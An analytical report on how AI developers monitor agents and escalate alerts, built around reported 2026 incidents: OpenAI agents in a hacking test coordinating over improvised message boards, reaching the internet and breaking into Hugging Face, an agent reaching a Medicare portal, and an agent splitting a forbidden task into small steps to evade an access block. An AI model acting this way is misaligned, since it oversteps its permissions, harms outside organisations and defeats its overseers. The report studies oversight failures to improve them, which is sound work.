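In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence of warnings and decisions.

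| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board | The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
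| 5 July | An internal software server had failed the night before. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
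| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity linked to a hacking test | Responders investigated |
| 20 July | They found evidence that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the June alert. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the dates of the attack. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board from 8 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Checking one flag for each of the 1,200 agents would take a reviewer at the invented company 120 hours.

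METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the evidence about who received the alerts and what they decided comes only from OpenAI.

#### Several links failed

On 27 June the escalation path failed at the decision step. The tool raised a flag, and responders investigated and worked out what the agents were doing. More staff or a faster monitor would not have helped, because the responders didn't consider what they found serious enough to stop the test.

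The decision is easier to criticise now than it was at the time, because the agents were taking a hacking test and some suspicious activity was to be expected. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

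Stopping the June test alone would probably not have prevented the attack, because METR traces the attack to tests that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. OpenAI would also have had to hold back later tests until it understood how the agents were communicating. An escalation rule should therefore require reviewers to decide whether to stop all runs of the same kind, as well as the flagged run.

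In early July the failure was in communication. The responders acted quickly, on the same day as the alert, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or its significance, although other staff had seen one in May and June. They repaired the server and let the tests resume two days later. By 8 July agents had a new message board and internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having known in May that its models could reach the internet. A team within the company knew, but that knowledge was of little use until it reached someone who could hold back the tests. A drill could test this by giving one team a warning and checking whether the next team on duty hears of it.

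Detection failed between 8 and 19 July. OpenAI's security tool raised its alert six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Anyone who looked only at the length of the attack might wrongly conclude that OpenAI contained it within three days.

Responders stopped the tests quickly once they understood the situation on 20 July, but shutting down the models took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the model family involved, but then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July. A live-stop drill can test for this problem by having staff list every place where a given model is running.

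The three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all fell on weekends. Three alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to include weekends in unannounced call-outs.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests when nobody answers the page, and to stop all tests of a given type at once.

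This rule reverses the default that applied in June. The June activity was real, so the new rule would have required responders to pause the test. But they might have mistakenly dismissed the alert as false because the agents were only taking a hacking test. OpenAI could find out how staff would apply the rule by sending the June alert to people who have not studied the incident.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging evidence about detection, although OpenAI made the calculation already knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. It doesn't show that the security team would have stopped the attack. In June, the tests continued even though staff had two weeks' warning.

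### The slow stop in September

In September an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot that it was not supposed to reach. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it 3 minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

| Lag | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Action to flag | Up to 15 minutes | 9% |
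| Flag to review | 3 minutes | 2% |
| Review to stop | 150 minutes | 89% |

Detection and the start of the review worked well. The response failed between the review and the stop, where the delay was five times the 30 minutes specified in the rule OpenAI had published the month before. Halving the time the monitor needed would have shortened the whole response by less than 5%.

These times include both the decision to stop the agent and the stop itself. The reviewer may have spent two hours working out what the agent was doing, or may have decided at once and then had trouble killing the run. Clearer criteria would help in the first case, and a better tool for stopping runs would help in the second. Staff may also have restricted the agent before they killed the run, in which case the danger ended earlier than the time in the table.

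Whether 168 minutes was too slow depends on how soon the agent could cause harm. If the danger was that it would go on to attack other systems, stopping it after 20 minutes could have made a large difference. If the danger was that it would reveal something confidential in its first message, even the flag came too late, and only a technical block could have prevented the harm.

### The Medicare portal

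Pistillo and colleagues include among the year's incidents one in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government web portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Lag | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's learning of it | 32 days | 91 days |
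| OpenAI's learning of it to telling the government | 10 days | 40 days |
| Access to telling the government | 72 days | 101 days |

Detection failed here too, and for much longer than in July. Even a skilled on-call team would have made no difference during those weeks, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to review or stop.

Notification failed next. By August it was probably too late to stop the agent, but the portal's operators could still have checked which records it had seen, closed the route it had used and warned anyone affected. They couldn't start until OpenAI told them. By contrast, when OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, it contacted the company the same day.

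OpenAI may have needed some of the time to confirm what had happened. A company can shorten this step by sending a brief first warning and the details later, whatever deadline the law sets for a full report. It can also include notification in its drills. At the invented company, the observer could keep timing after the stop until someone has found the right contact at the customer and reached a person there.

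### Why incident records are a biased sample

These incidents show that each link can fail, but not how often. Suppose agents at the invented company take 1,000 dangerous actions over several years, and the company detects, acts on and contains them at the rates used earlier.

| Outcome | Number | Would it appear in an incident record? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects the action | 100 | Only if an outsider notices, or if staff find it later |
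| Staff detect it but act too late | 180 | Probably |
| Staff act in time but fail to contain it | 36 | Probably |
| Staff stop it | 684 | Often not, because nothing happened |

In a record of the 216 probable entries, detection would seem perfect because the record would include only actions that somebody detected. The response would seem useless because it would have failed every time, although the real success rate is 68.4%.

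The company can correct part of this by recording the same times for every dangerous action that its staff stop. It would then have 684 successes among 900 detected actions, or 76%. That rate is still too high because it leaves out the 100 undetected actions, whose number the company can estimate only by using seeded cases or searching old logs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs for similar behaviour. A developer that searches this thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents behave no worse.

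Developers also choose much of what they publish. OpenAI released the September times voluntarily, and if another company has published none, that isn't evidence that it responds faster. Pistillo and colleagues say this year's incidents involved all the leading AI companies. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected its judgement during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions.

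Drills, like seeded cases, overstate performance if staff recognise them. Comparing drills with incident records can expose this. If the invented company's drills always end within 40 minutes but its real stops usually take two hours, the drills are too easy. Srivastava offers the untested hypothesis that such estimates of how well a company intervenes will predict how well it later contains real failures. Until someone tests this, a company should use drill results mainly to find weak links and should not assume that its success rate in drills will hold in an emergency.

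## Keeping the evidence current and having it audited

A seeded test or a drill describes the agents, staff and workload that a company had at the time. Suppose the invented company's reviewers finish a long seeded test at the end of March and pass it, missing 8 of 179 dangerous cases. By the end of June, a lot has changed:

- The agents run on a new model, which writes more convincing explanations for its commands.
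- Engineers have raised the monitor's score threshold, so reviewers no longer see borderline cases.
- A redesigned screen shows only the five commands before the flagged one, where it used to show ten.
- Two of the five reviewers have left, and their replacements have never taken the test.
- The agents now work on payment systems, which none of the seeded cases covered.

Nobody has broken a rule, and the reviewers may be as good as they were in March, but the company no longer has evidence of it. The change of staff could be enough to undo the result. If the three remaining reviewers still miss about 4.5% of dangerous cases and the two newcomers miss 20%, a team that shares the work equally misses

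0.6 × 0.045 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.107,

which is over the company's 10% limit.

Financial auditors routinely warn that controls may become inadequate when conditions change, and that staff may come to follow them less closely. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) includes this warning in the model report in *AS 2201* (2007), the US standard for auditing the controls behind a listed company's accounts.

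### How much of the evidence a change undoes

Few companies have the resources to rerun every test after every change. Srivastava's R-BED therefore uses a record for each piece of evidence, listing the configuration tested, a review date and the components on which the result depends. Each dependency is rated critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the response depends on this rating and the size of the change.

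| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means that the company only records the change. In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can't support new decisions until someone reruns the test, and it supports the existing permission to operate only until a set deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim, so the claim goes back to "unresolved".

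The next table applies these rules to a change in the model behind the invented company's agents.

| Evidence | Dependency on the agents' model | After a minor update | After a major upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted dangers that the monitor flags | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Reviewers' miss rate on seeded cases | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| Time needed to stop a live agent | Peripheral | No effect | Review |
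| Response to night-time call-outs | None | No effect | No effect |

The call-out result depends on the duty roster and the phone system, so a new model doesn't affect it. If the result's record listed no dependencies, Srivastava would require a retest after any change larger than a patch, because nobody could show that the change was harmless.

The entry for the reviewers' miss rate is open to dispute, because a more persuasive model could make reviewers miss more. If the company declares this dependency on the model critical, a major upgrade invalidates the March result, and the company must reconsider whether to let the agents keep running. If it calls the dependency relevant and the upgrade minor, a colleague only has to confirm that the old result still holds. Both labels require judgement, and managers who want to launch the new model have a reason to choose the milder ones. The company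 should declare the dependencies when a test ends, before anyone knows what the next upgrade will be, and let someone with no stake in the launch decide how large the change is.

Srivastava tracks components such as models, prompts, tools and permissions. The company should also track the reviewers, the length of their shifts and the number of flags. The PCAOB says that changes in key staff, or in the volume or nature of the work, can raise the risk of a control failing, and auditors need more evidence when that risk is higher.

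Small changes can also add up. Each edit to the wording on the reviewers' screen might count as a patch that does not affect the evidence, but a dozen edits could make the screen very different. R-BED does not model this accumulation, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit. The company could, for example, treat every fifth patch as a minor change.

#### When upgrades come faster than tests

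If the company adopts a new model every three months, it will replace each model before it can finish a six-month seeded test of its reviewers on that model's behaviour.

A short test can reveal a large rise in the reviewers' miss rate. Suppose the company seeds 20 dangerous cases in the week after an upgrade and treats four or more misses as an alarm. If the true miss rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is under 2%. If it has jumped to 40%, the alarm has a 98% chance of going off. However, a rise to 20% would fail to trigger the alarm about four times in ten, so three misses or fewer would not show that the reviewers still meet the 10% limit. Seeding so many cases in one week could also make the reviewers unusually alert.

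While the longer retest runs, the company could give the new model only 5% of the work. That would limit the damage, but an agent doing that work could still steal customer records. When evidence about severe or irreversible harm is missing, Srivastava does not accept a limit on scale alone and also requires the company to name a tested control, outside the model, that blocks the path to that harm. For example, the company could remove the new model's access to customer records until the reviewers pass the retest.

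#### Expiry without a known change

Evidence also needs a review date, because some changes escape notice. Reviewers may gradually start reading only the flagged command, or agents may take on new kinds of task without anyone deciding that they should. For the most serious and least proven risks, Srivastava suggests a weekly human review of the signals, a monthly retest of the controls and authorisation for at most 90 days. If the controls are independently verified, the evidence is current and detection is fast, the retest becomes quarterly and authorisation can last 180 days. These intervals are illustrative and don't come from data.

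A monthly retest with 30 new cases would be weak evidence by itself, because it can support the 10% limit only if reviewers miss none. The company could instead seed one case a day throughout the year and judge its reviewers on the last six months. It should still check the latest month separately, because a six-month average can hide a serious recent decline. If reviewers missed 5% for five months and 30% in the sixth, the average would be only about 9%.

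### What an auditor can establish

Customers and regulators can't watch the reviewers work, so they often depend on an auditor's report. The auditor tests design and operating effectiveness separately. The PCAOB considers a control well designed if it would achieve its purpose when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. A control operates effectively if staff actually carry it out that way and have that competence and authority. If the company's policy doesn't mention unanswered flags, the design is deficient. If the policy lets reviewers pause a run but nobody has given their accounts permission, the design may be sound, but the control doesn't operate effectively.

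Auditors have four main ways to test a control. The table lists them in PCAOB's order, from the least evidence to the most.

| Method | What the auditor does at the invented company | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks reviewers how they handle a flag | Whether they know the rule | Whether they follow it |
| Observation | Sits with a reviewer for part of a shift | That this reviewer followed the rule with an auditor present | What happens on other shifts |
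| Inspection of records | Reads the log entries for a sample of flags | Whether each entry has its timestamps, decision and reason | Whether the reviewer read the case or judged it correctly |
| Reperformance | Judges a sample of flags again from the full log, without seeing the first decision | Whether a second competent person decides the same way | Who is right when they differ, and what the monitor never flagged |

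Inquiry, or asking staff about a control, is never enough on its own to conclude that the control is effective. Reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the control, is the most informative method, but it works better for accounts than for AI review. Two people who reconcile the same bank statement should reach the same total, whereas the reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately about which agent actions were risky, so the company would need a third person to settle disagreements. An auditor who rereads a case also learns what the right decision was, but not how hard it was for the reviewer to reach it at 4 a.m. with six minutes to decide.

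A clean safety record can't replace these tests. The PCAOB doesn't let auditors conclude that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. They must test the control directly. Likewise, a year without a data theft at the invented company may only mean that no agent tried one.

#### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

Software companies often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, commonly six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and results. The PCAOB draws the same distinction for reports on outside service providers, and does not accept a report as evidence that controls operated effectively unless it includes tests of those controls.

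A customer of the invented company should therefore ask for a Type 2 report and read the description of the controls. If the control is "a reviewer decides on every flag within 16 minutes and records a reason", a clean report means the auditor found reviewers doing this, but it doesn't show whether they missed dangerous cases. The company could instead define the control as "reviewers miss at most 10% of seeded dangerous cases", which the auditor could then test.

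#### Carrying a result forward

An audit can also become outdated. The PCAOB considers tests more informative when they cover a longer period and take place close to the date of the company's own assessment. If an auditor tests the review step in June for a report as of December, they must decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. This depends on the kind of control, the strength of the June results, the time left and any significant changes.

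Auditors can sometimes rely on an earlier year's test of a fully automated control if they confirm that the software hasn't changed and that the company still controls who may change it. The PCAOB allows this because such controls generally don't break down through human failure. At the invented company, an auditor could do this for the software rule that pauses a run after ten unanswered minutes, but not for the reviewers' judgement.

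The monitor is a harder case. It is automated, and its code and settings may be the same as last year, but the auditor would still need to test it again after a model upgrade. PCAOB warns that an automated control may rest on an assumption that no longer holds, as when a program written for positive amounts starts to receive negative ones. Similarly, an unchanged monitor may fail once the agents' new model behaves in ways the monitor has never encountered.

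### What 25 clean records prove

Suppose the auditor draws 25 of a month's 3,600 review records at random and finds that reviewers followed the written procedure in all of them. The zero-failure formula used earlier for seeded cases gives

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

The auditor can be 95% confident that reviewers depart from the procedure in no more than about 11.3% of cases, which still allows for around 400 faulty records a month. If one of the 25 records had contained a deviation, the upper bound would have been 17.6%. To bring the bound below 5%, the auditor would need 59 records without a deviation.

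These figures measure compliance with the procedure, not whether the reviewers made the right decisions. An auditor could check the decisions by reperforming all 25 reviews, but a random sample of that size is unlikely to include the ones that matter most. In the month described at the start, only 30 of the 3,600 flags marked dangerous actions, and reviewers wrongly closed 6 of those 30 flags.

| The random sample of 25 contains | Chance |
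|---|---|
| No dangerous flag | 81% |
| At least one dangerous flag | 19% |
| At least one dangerous flag that reviewers wrongly closed | 4% |

Even an auditor with perfect judgement would therefore probably find no missed danger, although the reviewers missed one dangerous flag in five.

A targeted sample is more likely to include a wrongly closed flag. Suppose three of the six wrongly closed flags are among the 100 closed flags with the highest monitor scores. If the auditor draws all 25 records from those 100, the chance of including at least one of the three rises to 58%. The auditor could also concentrate on flags that reviewers closed within seconds. The auditor can't use a targeted sample to calculate an error rate for all flags, so the results of seeded cases are still needed.

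#### Choosing the auditor

The PCAOB lets auditors use other people's work in proportion to those people's competence and objectivity. If either is low, auditors shouldn't use the work, even if the other is high. For the company, this rules out both a consultant who has never read an agent's log and the reviewers' own supervisor.

An outsider has fewer conflicts of interest but may not be given enough access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which examines a system's outcomes after deployment, from assurance, which examines both the outcomes and the process behind them throughout the system's life. By these definitions, much of a financial auditor's work on controls would be assurance. Kim and colleagues tried their assurance framework on a document-tagging tool at a company and a housing-allocation tool at a public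 agency, and interviewed six experts.

The results gave early evidence that the framework is usable and can identify problems. But Kim and colleagues did not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes, so a company can't conclude from a good process rating that its reviewers catch more dangerous actions. The outside assessor should see the seeded cases and raw scores as well as the policy and training records.

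### What the EU requires as proof

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a test of human oversight. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override an output and stop the system safely. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

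A separate article of the Act, Article 9, covers risk management. Providers must keep a documented risk management system and update it regularly throughout the AI system's life (*Article 9*, online copy by INNOQ). They must also test high-risk systems, both to choose suitable risk measures and to make sure the systems meet the Act's requirements (*Article 9*, European Commission). They must test before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance (copy published by DATUREX, a data protection firm).

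The two articles together require a procedure, a record and a test of the AI system, but it is less clear whether they require a test of the human reviewers. On a strict reading they do, because effective oversight is one of the requirements the system has to meet. A reviewer's miss rate could then be one of the thresholds, although neither article sets a maximum rate. On a looser reading, the provider only has to show that the stop button works and the screen displays the necessary information. The looser reading has some support in the text, since the duty is to test the system, and the reviewers often work for the customer who deploys it.

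*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers a similar range of options for regulators, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist would be cheap to apply to thousands of systems, but a company could pass it with reviewers who miss most dangers.

Harmonised standards could settle the question, because a provider that follows one can be presumed to comply with the law. Lawmakers were still waiting for standards in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delayed standards for high-risk systems in its recitals as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

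#### Later dates and older systems

That regulation, better known as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the human oversight rule and the duty to test, without changing the oversight rule's wording. Both now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The invented company's coding agents would probably fall outside both groups, so the company would need its own reasons to validate its reviewers.

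If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing all of a system's reviewers or doubling their workload would probably not count as a design change, so the system could stay outside the rules even though people now oversee it much less well.

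Providers and deployers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who operate their systems. The European Union clarified in the amended text that this duty doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. A company can therefore comply by training its reviewers, without showing that they learned to recognise a dangerous command.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance, with a template, on the plans providers must write for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may appoint independent auditors and order access to the systems it supervises. These include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

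### Incident deadlines and management systems

Rules for the largest AI developers rely more on publication and reporting deadlines. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice commit to reporting serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened.

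A reporting deadline tests one part of an escalation path, the notification step. If a developer reports late, that step failed. But a developer that reports on time may have taken months to notice the incident, and most reviews never lead to a report. None of these rules sets a minimum share of dangerous actions that reviewers must catch.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can obtain a certificate for it. According to Srivastava, it covers what an organisation should achieve and govern but does not specify how test results should lead to a decision about deployment. A certificate is therefore mainly evidence of procedures and records. If the invented company had one, a customer could reasonably expect named owners and a process for handling problems, but would still have to ask for the reviewers' miss rate.

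### The comparison with medical devices

Medical-device makers have to go further under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and verify that each risk control is both in place and effective. For example, if an infusion pump requires a nurse to confirm any unusually high dose, the manufacturer needs evidence that the confirmation screen appears and that it reduces the risk of an overdose.

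The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how to get such evidence in its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. The manufacturer recruits people like the device's real users, gives them about as much training as real users would get, and has them use the final design under realistic conditions. The test covers the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask participants what went wrong.

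The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, 15 participants have a 79% chance of revealing it. But if all 15 perform a task correctly, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 18%. These tests are therefore better at finding faults in a screen or an instruction than at establishing a low error rate. This is why the FDA puts more weight on the causes of errors than on their number.

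The invented company could run a similar test before it launches a new review screen. It employs only five reviewers, so it would have to recruit engineers with comparable experience. If several of them missed a stray password because it had scrolled out of view, the company could fix the screen before a real agent exploited the gap.

The main difference is that a test result stays valid for less time for an AI agent than for a drug pump. A pump's confirmation screen may stay the same for years, but an AI company may replace the agent's model several times a year, and a new model may write more persuasive requests for approval. The company would therefore have to repeat the test far more often than a pump manufacturer does.

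## What AI developers document and what they have tested

AI developers have published much more about the software that monitors their AI systems than about the people who act on its alerts. OpenAI and Anthropic both report how many cases their staff review, but these counts don't measure whether the reviewers were right. Pistillo and colleagues know of no developer that has published a test of its reviewers.

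AI developers use human review in three settings. Some reviewers check what the company's own agents have done, others investigate customers who may be misusing its models, and committees and executives decide whether to train or release a model. A company needs separate evidence that review works in each setting, because someone who is good at recognising a customer's fraud scheme may be poor at judging whether a new model is safe.

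### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's post *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (March 2026) describes how the company monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can inspect the code behind some of the company's safeguards and might try to alter it. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on one of OpenAI's models reads each session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning. It gives suspicious sessions a severity level, and members of two safety and security teams investigate them.

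OpenAI gave these figures after running the system for five months:

- The monitor had read tens of millions of sessions. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local setups, was outside its coverage.
- The latest version reads a session within 30 minutes of its end.
- About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.
- No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.
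- The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and some that they might have missed.

The 0.1% of sessions outside this coverage amounts to 10,000 out of 10 million, or ten times the number of alerts. The coverage figure also applies only to standard coding work, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI claims to monitor its most advanced models in "most" settings, and that some of its agents have launched runs with monitoring disabled.

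The 30 minutes is how long the monitor may take to raise an alert after a session ends, and a person can start to look only after that alert. If an agent does something dangerous 20 minutes into a three-hour session, the alert could come as late as 3 hours and 10 minutes after the action. OpenAI now separately gives on-call staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says that a faster monitor would be more valuable for security and might eventually check actions before agents take them.

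The match with employee reports is encouraging, but how strong this evidence is depends on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK does not give. By the zero-failure formula used for seeded cases, the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate would be 26% after 10 reports without a miss and 3% after 100. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice. If an agent hid a subtle flaw in code, both the employee and the monitor could miss it, and the comparison would still show no misses.

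OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how many problems the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor's latest version scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test is easier than real use in several respects.

None of these figures measures how well the investigators perform. OpenAI may already have some of the data needed to measure this, because many of the 1,000 alerts came from its own tests, and whoever ran those tests knew the right answer. If OpenAI recorded how investigators judged each case before they learned where it came from, it could publish a catch rate. The record would be much less useful if investigators knew from the start that a colleague was testing the system. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work, so there is no published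 standard yet to judge its reviewers against.

In one session that OpenAI reviewed, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a forbidden task into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them. This is good evidence that reviewing old sessions can improve a system, but it doesn't show how many such sessions go unnoticed.

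### Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (each the log of one agent session) a week, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. Software then filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people review about 50 a week.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, based on another Anthropic figure, that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand.

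| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts on the platform | 50 to 100 million | 100% |
| Flagged by the monitors | About 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Reviewed by a person | About 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

A person therefore reads at most about one transcript in a million (0.0001%). For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate 0.001% to 0.01%, equivalent to 1,000 alerts among tens of millions of sessions. OpenAI's share is larger mainly because the totals differ. Its 1,000 alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, so investigators at the two companies seem to get a similar number of cases.

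Both shares count only dedicated safety reviews. Engineers also see agents' work when directing the agents or approving their code, although Anthropic has admitted that its teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

The share of flags that people review is more informative than the share of transcripts, since most transcripts are probably harmless. People review about 50 of every 100,000 flags, or one in 2,000, and software alone handles the rest. The result depends heavily on whether the software passes on the right 50.

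Anthropic says reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the session, and within a few days when a model is new. If an agent is sending out customer records, a review several days later can't stop it. On the invented company's bowtie diagram, such a review would either be a degradation control or help limit the damage afterwards.

A slow review could still prevent harm that takes months to develop. For example, if an agent planted a back door in the training code for a model that Anthropic planned to release months later, a person who found it after six days would have plenty of time to remove it. Anthropic's weekly figure would be easier to judge if the company said which dangers it expects these reviews to stop and how soon each could cause harm.

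Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". It may have run small tests, but this statement gives outsiders no basis for assuming that the reviewers have any particular catch rate.

Recursive summarisation means that a model condenses a long record in stages, by summarising its own summaries. Each stage is another opportunity to lose the decisive detail. If every stage keeps that detail 95% of the time, three stages keep it with a probability of

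0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857,

so one dangerous case in seven would look harmless by the time someone read the final summary. The 95% is invented. The example given earlier of a reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary is therefore close to real practice. Testers could measure the loss by planting a known danger deep in a long transcript.

Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and measures of review speed leave out cases that never reach a reviewer. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the August report, describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar says that the earliest of Anthropic's own hacking-test incidents went undetected for roughly three months.

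### What a surge would do to the reviewers

The earlier surge example uses Anthropic's figure of 50 reviews a week, at which a backlog of 5,000 would take 100 weeks to clear. Pistillo and colleagues say it is unclear whether reviewers could speed up enough in an emergency, which depends on how long each case takes. The table shows the work involved for three hypothetical review times, assuming reviewers work 40 hours a week.

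| Time per case | Work in a normal week | Work in the surge | Reviewers needed to clear it in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5 hours | 500 hours | 13 |
| 1 hour | 50 hours | 5,000 hours | 125 |
| 8 hours | 400 hours | 40,000 hours | 1,000 |

A company with thousands of employees could find 13 people to clear the backlog if each review takes six minutes, but it has no realistic way to clear it if each review takes a day. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the average time per case and the number of trained reviewers available.

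The example also has to involve flags that reach human reviewers. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, so 5,000 more would add only 5%. If the software filtered them in the usual proportion, reviewers would receive two or three extra cases and wouldn't notice a surge. A backlog would form only if the filter classified the new flags as serious and passed them on.

It therefore matters whether the filter passes on every case above some level of suspicion or always passes on roughly the 50 most suspicious. If it uses a threshold, staff will see the queue grow in an emergency. If it uses a fixed limit, the queue will look normal while thousands of serious cases wait unread. A surge drill would reveal the difference, provided that testers add the flags before the filter.

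### Customers who misuse the models

People who review customers are dealing with other people, who may change their methods after a ban. The published evidence on this kind of review is mostly case studies and counts, such as OpenAI's count of police referrals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic labels each group of abusers and tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, breadth or depth of the group's attacks.

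Other companies can learn what to look for from these cases, which also show that investigators do find abuse. Like incident records, the cases include only what someone noticed.

A developer could test its investigators with planted accounts. Some would imitate known fraud or hacking campaigns, and others would look similar but be harmless, such as the account of a teacher preparing a computer security course. The developer would count how many of each kind the investigators banned. People who lose their accounts often appeal, which can give the developer some evidence of wrongful bans without a test. But criminals whose accounts stay open have no reason to complain, so only planted accounts or later discoveries can show what the investigators miss.

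The developer would also have to check where its filters are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is about conversations that a test of the filters would not cover. Investigators who depend on a filter's alerts get none from conversations in which it is off.

### Release decisions by committees and executives

Release decisions are much rarer than flags, and senior people make them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards that a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently" minimised. For the "Critical" threshold,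 it also requires safeguards during development.

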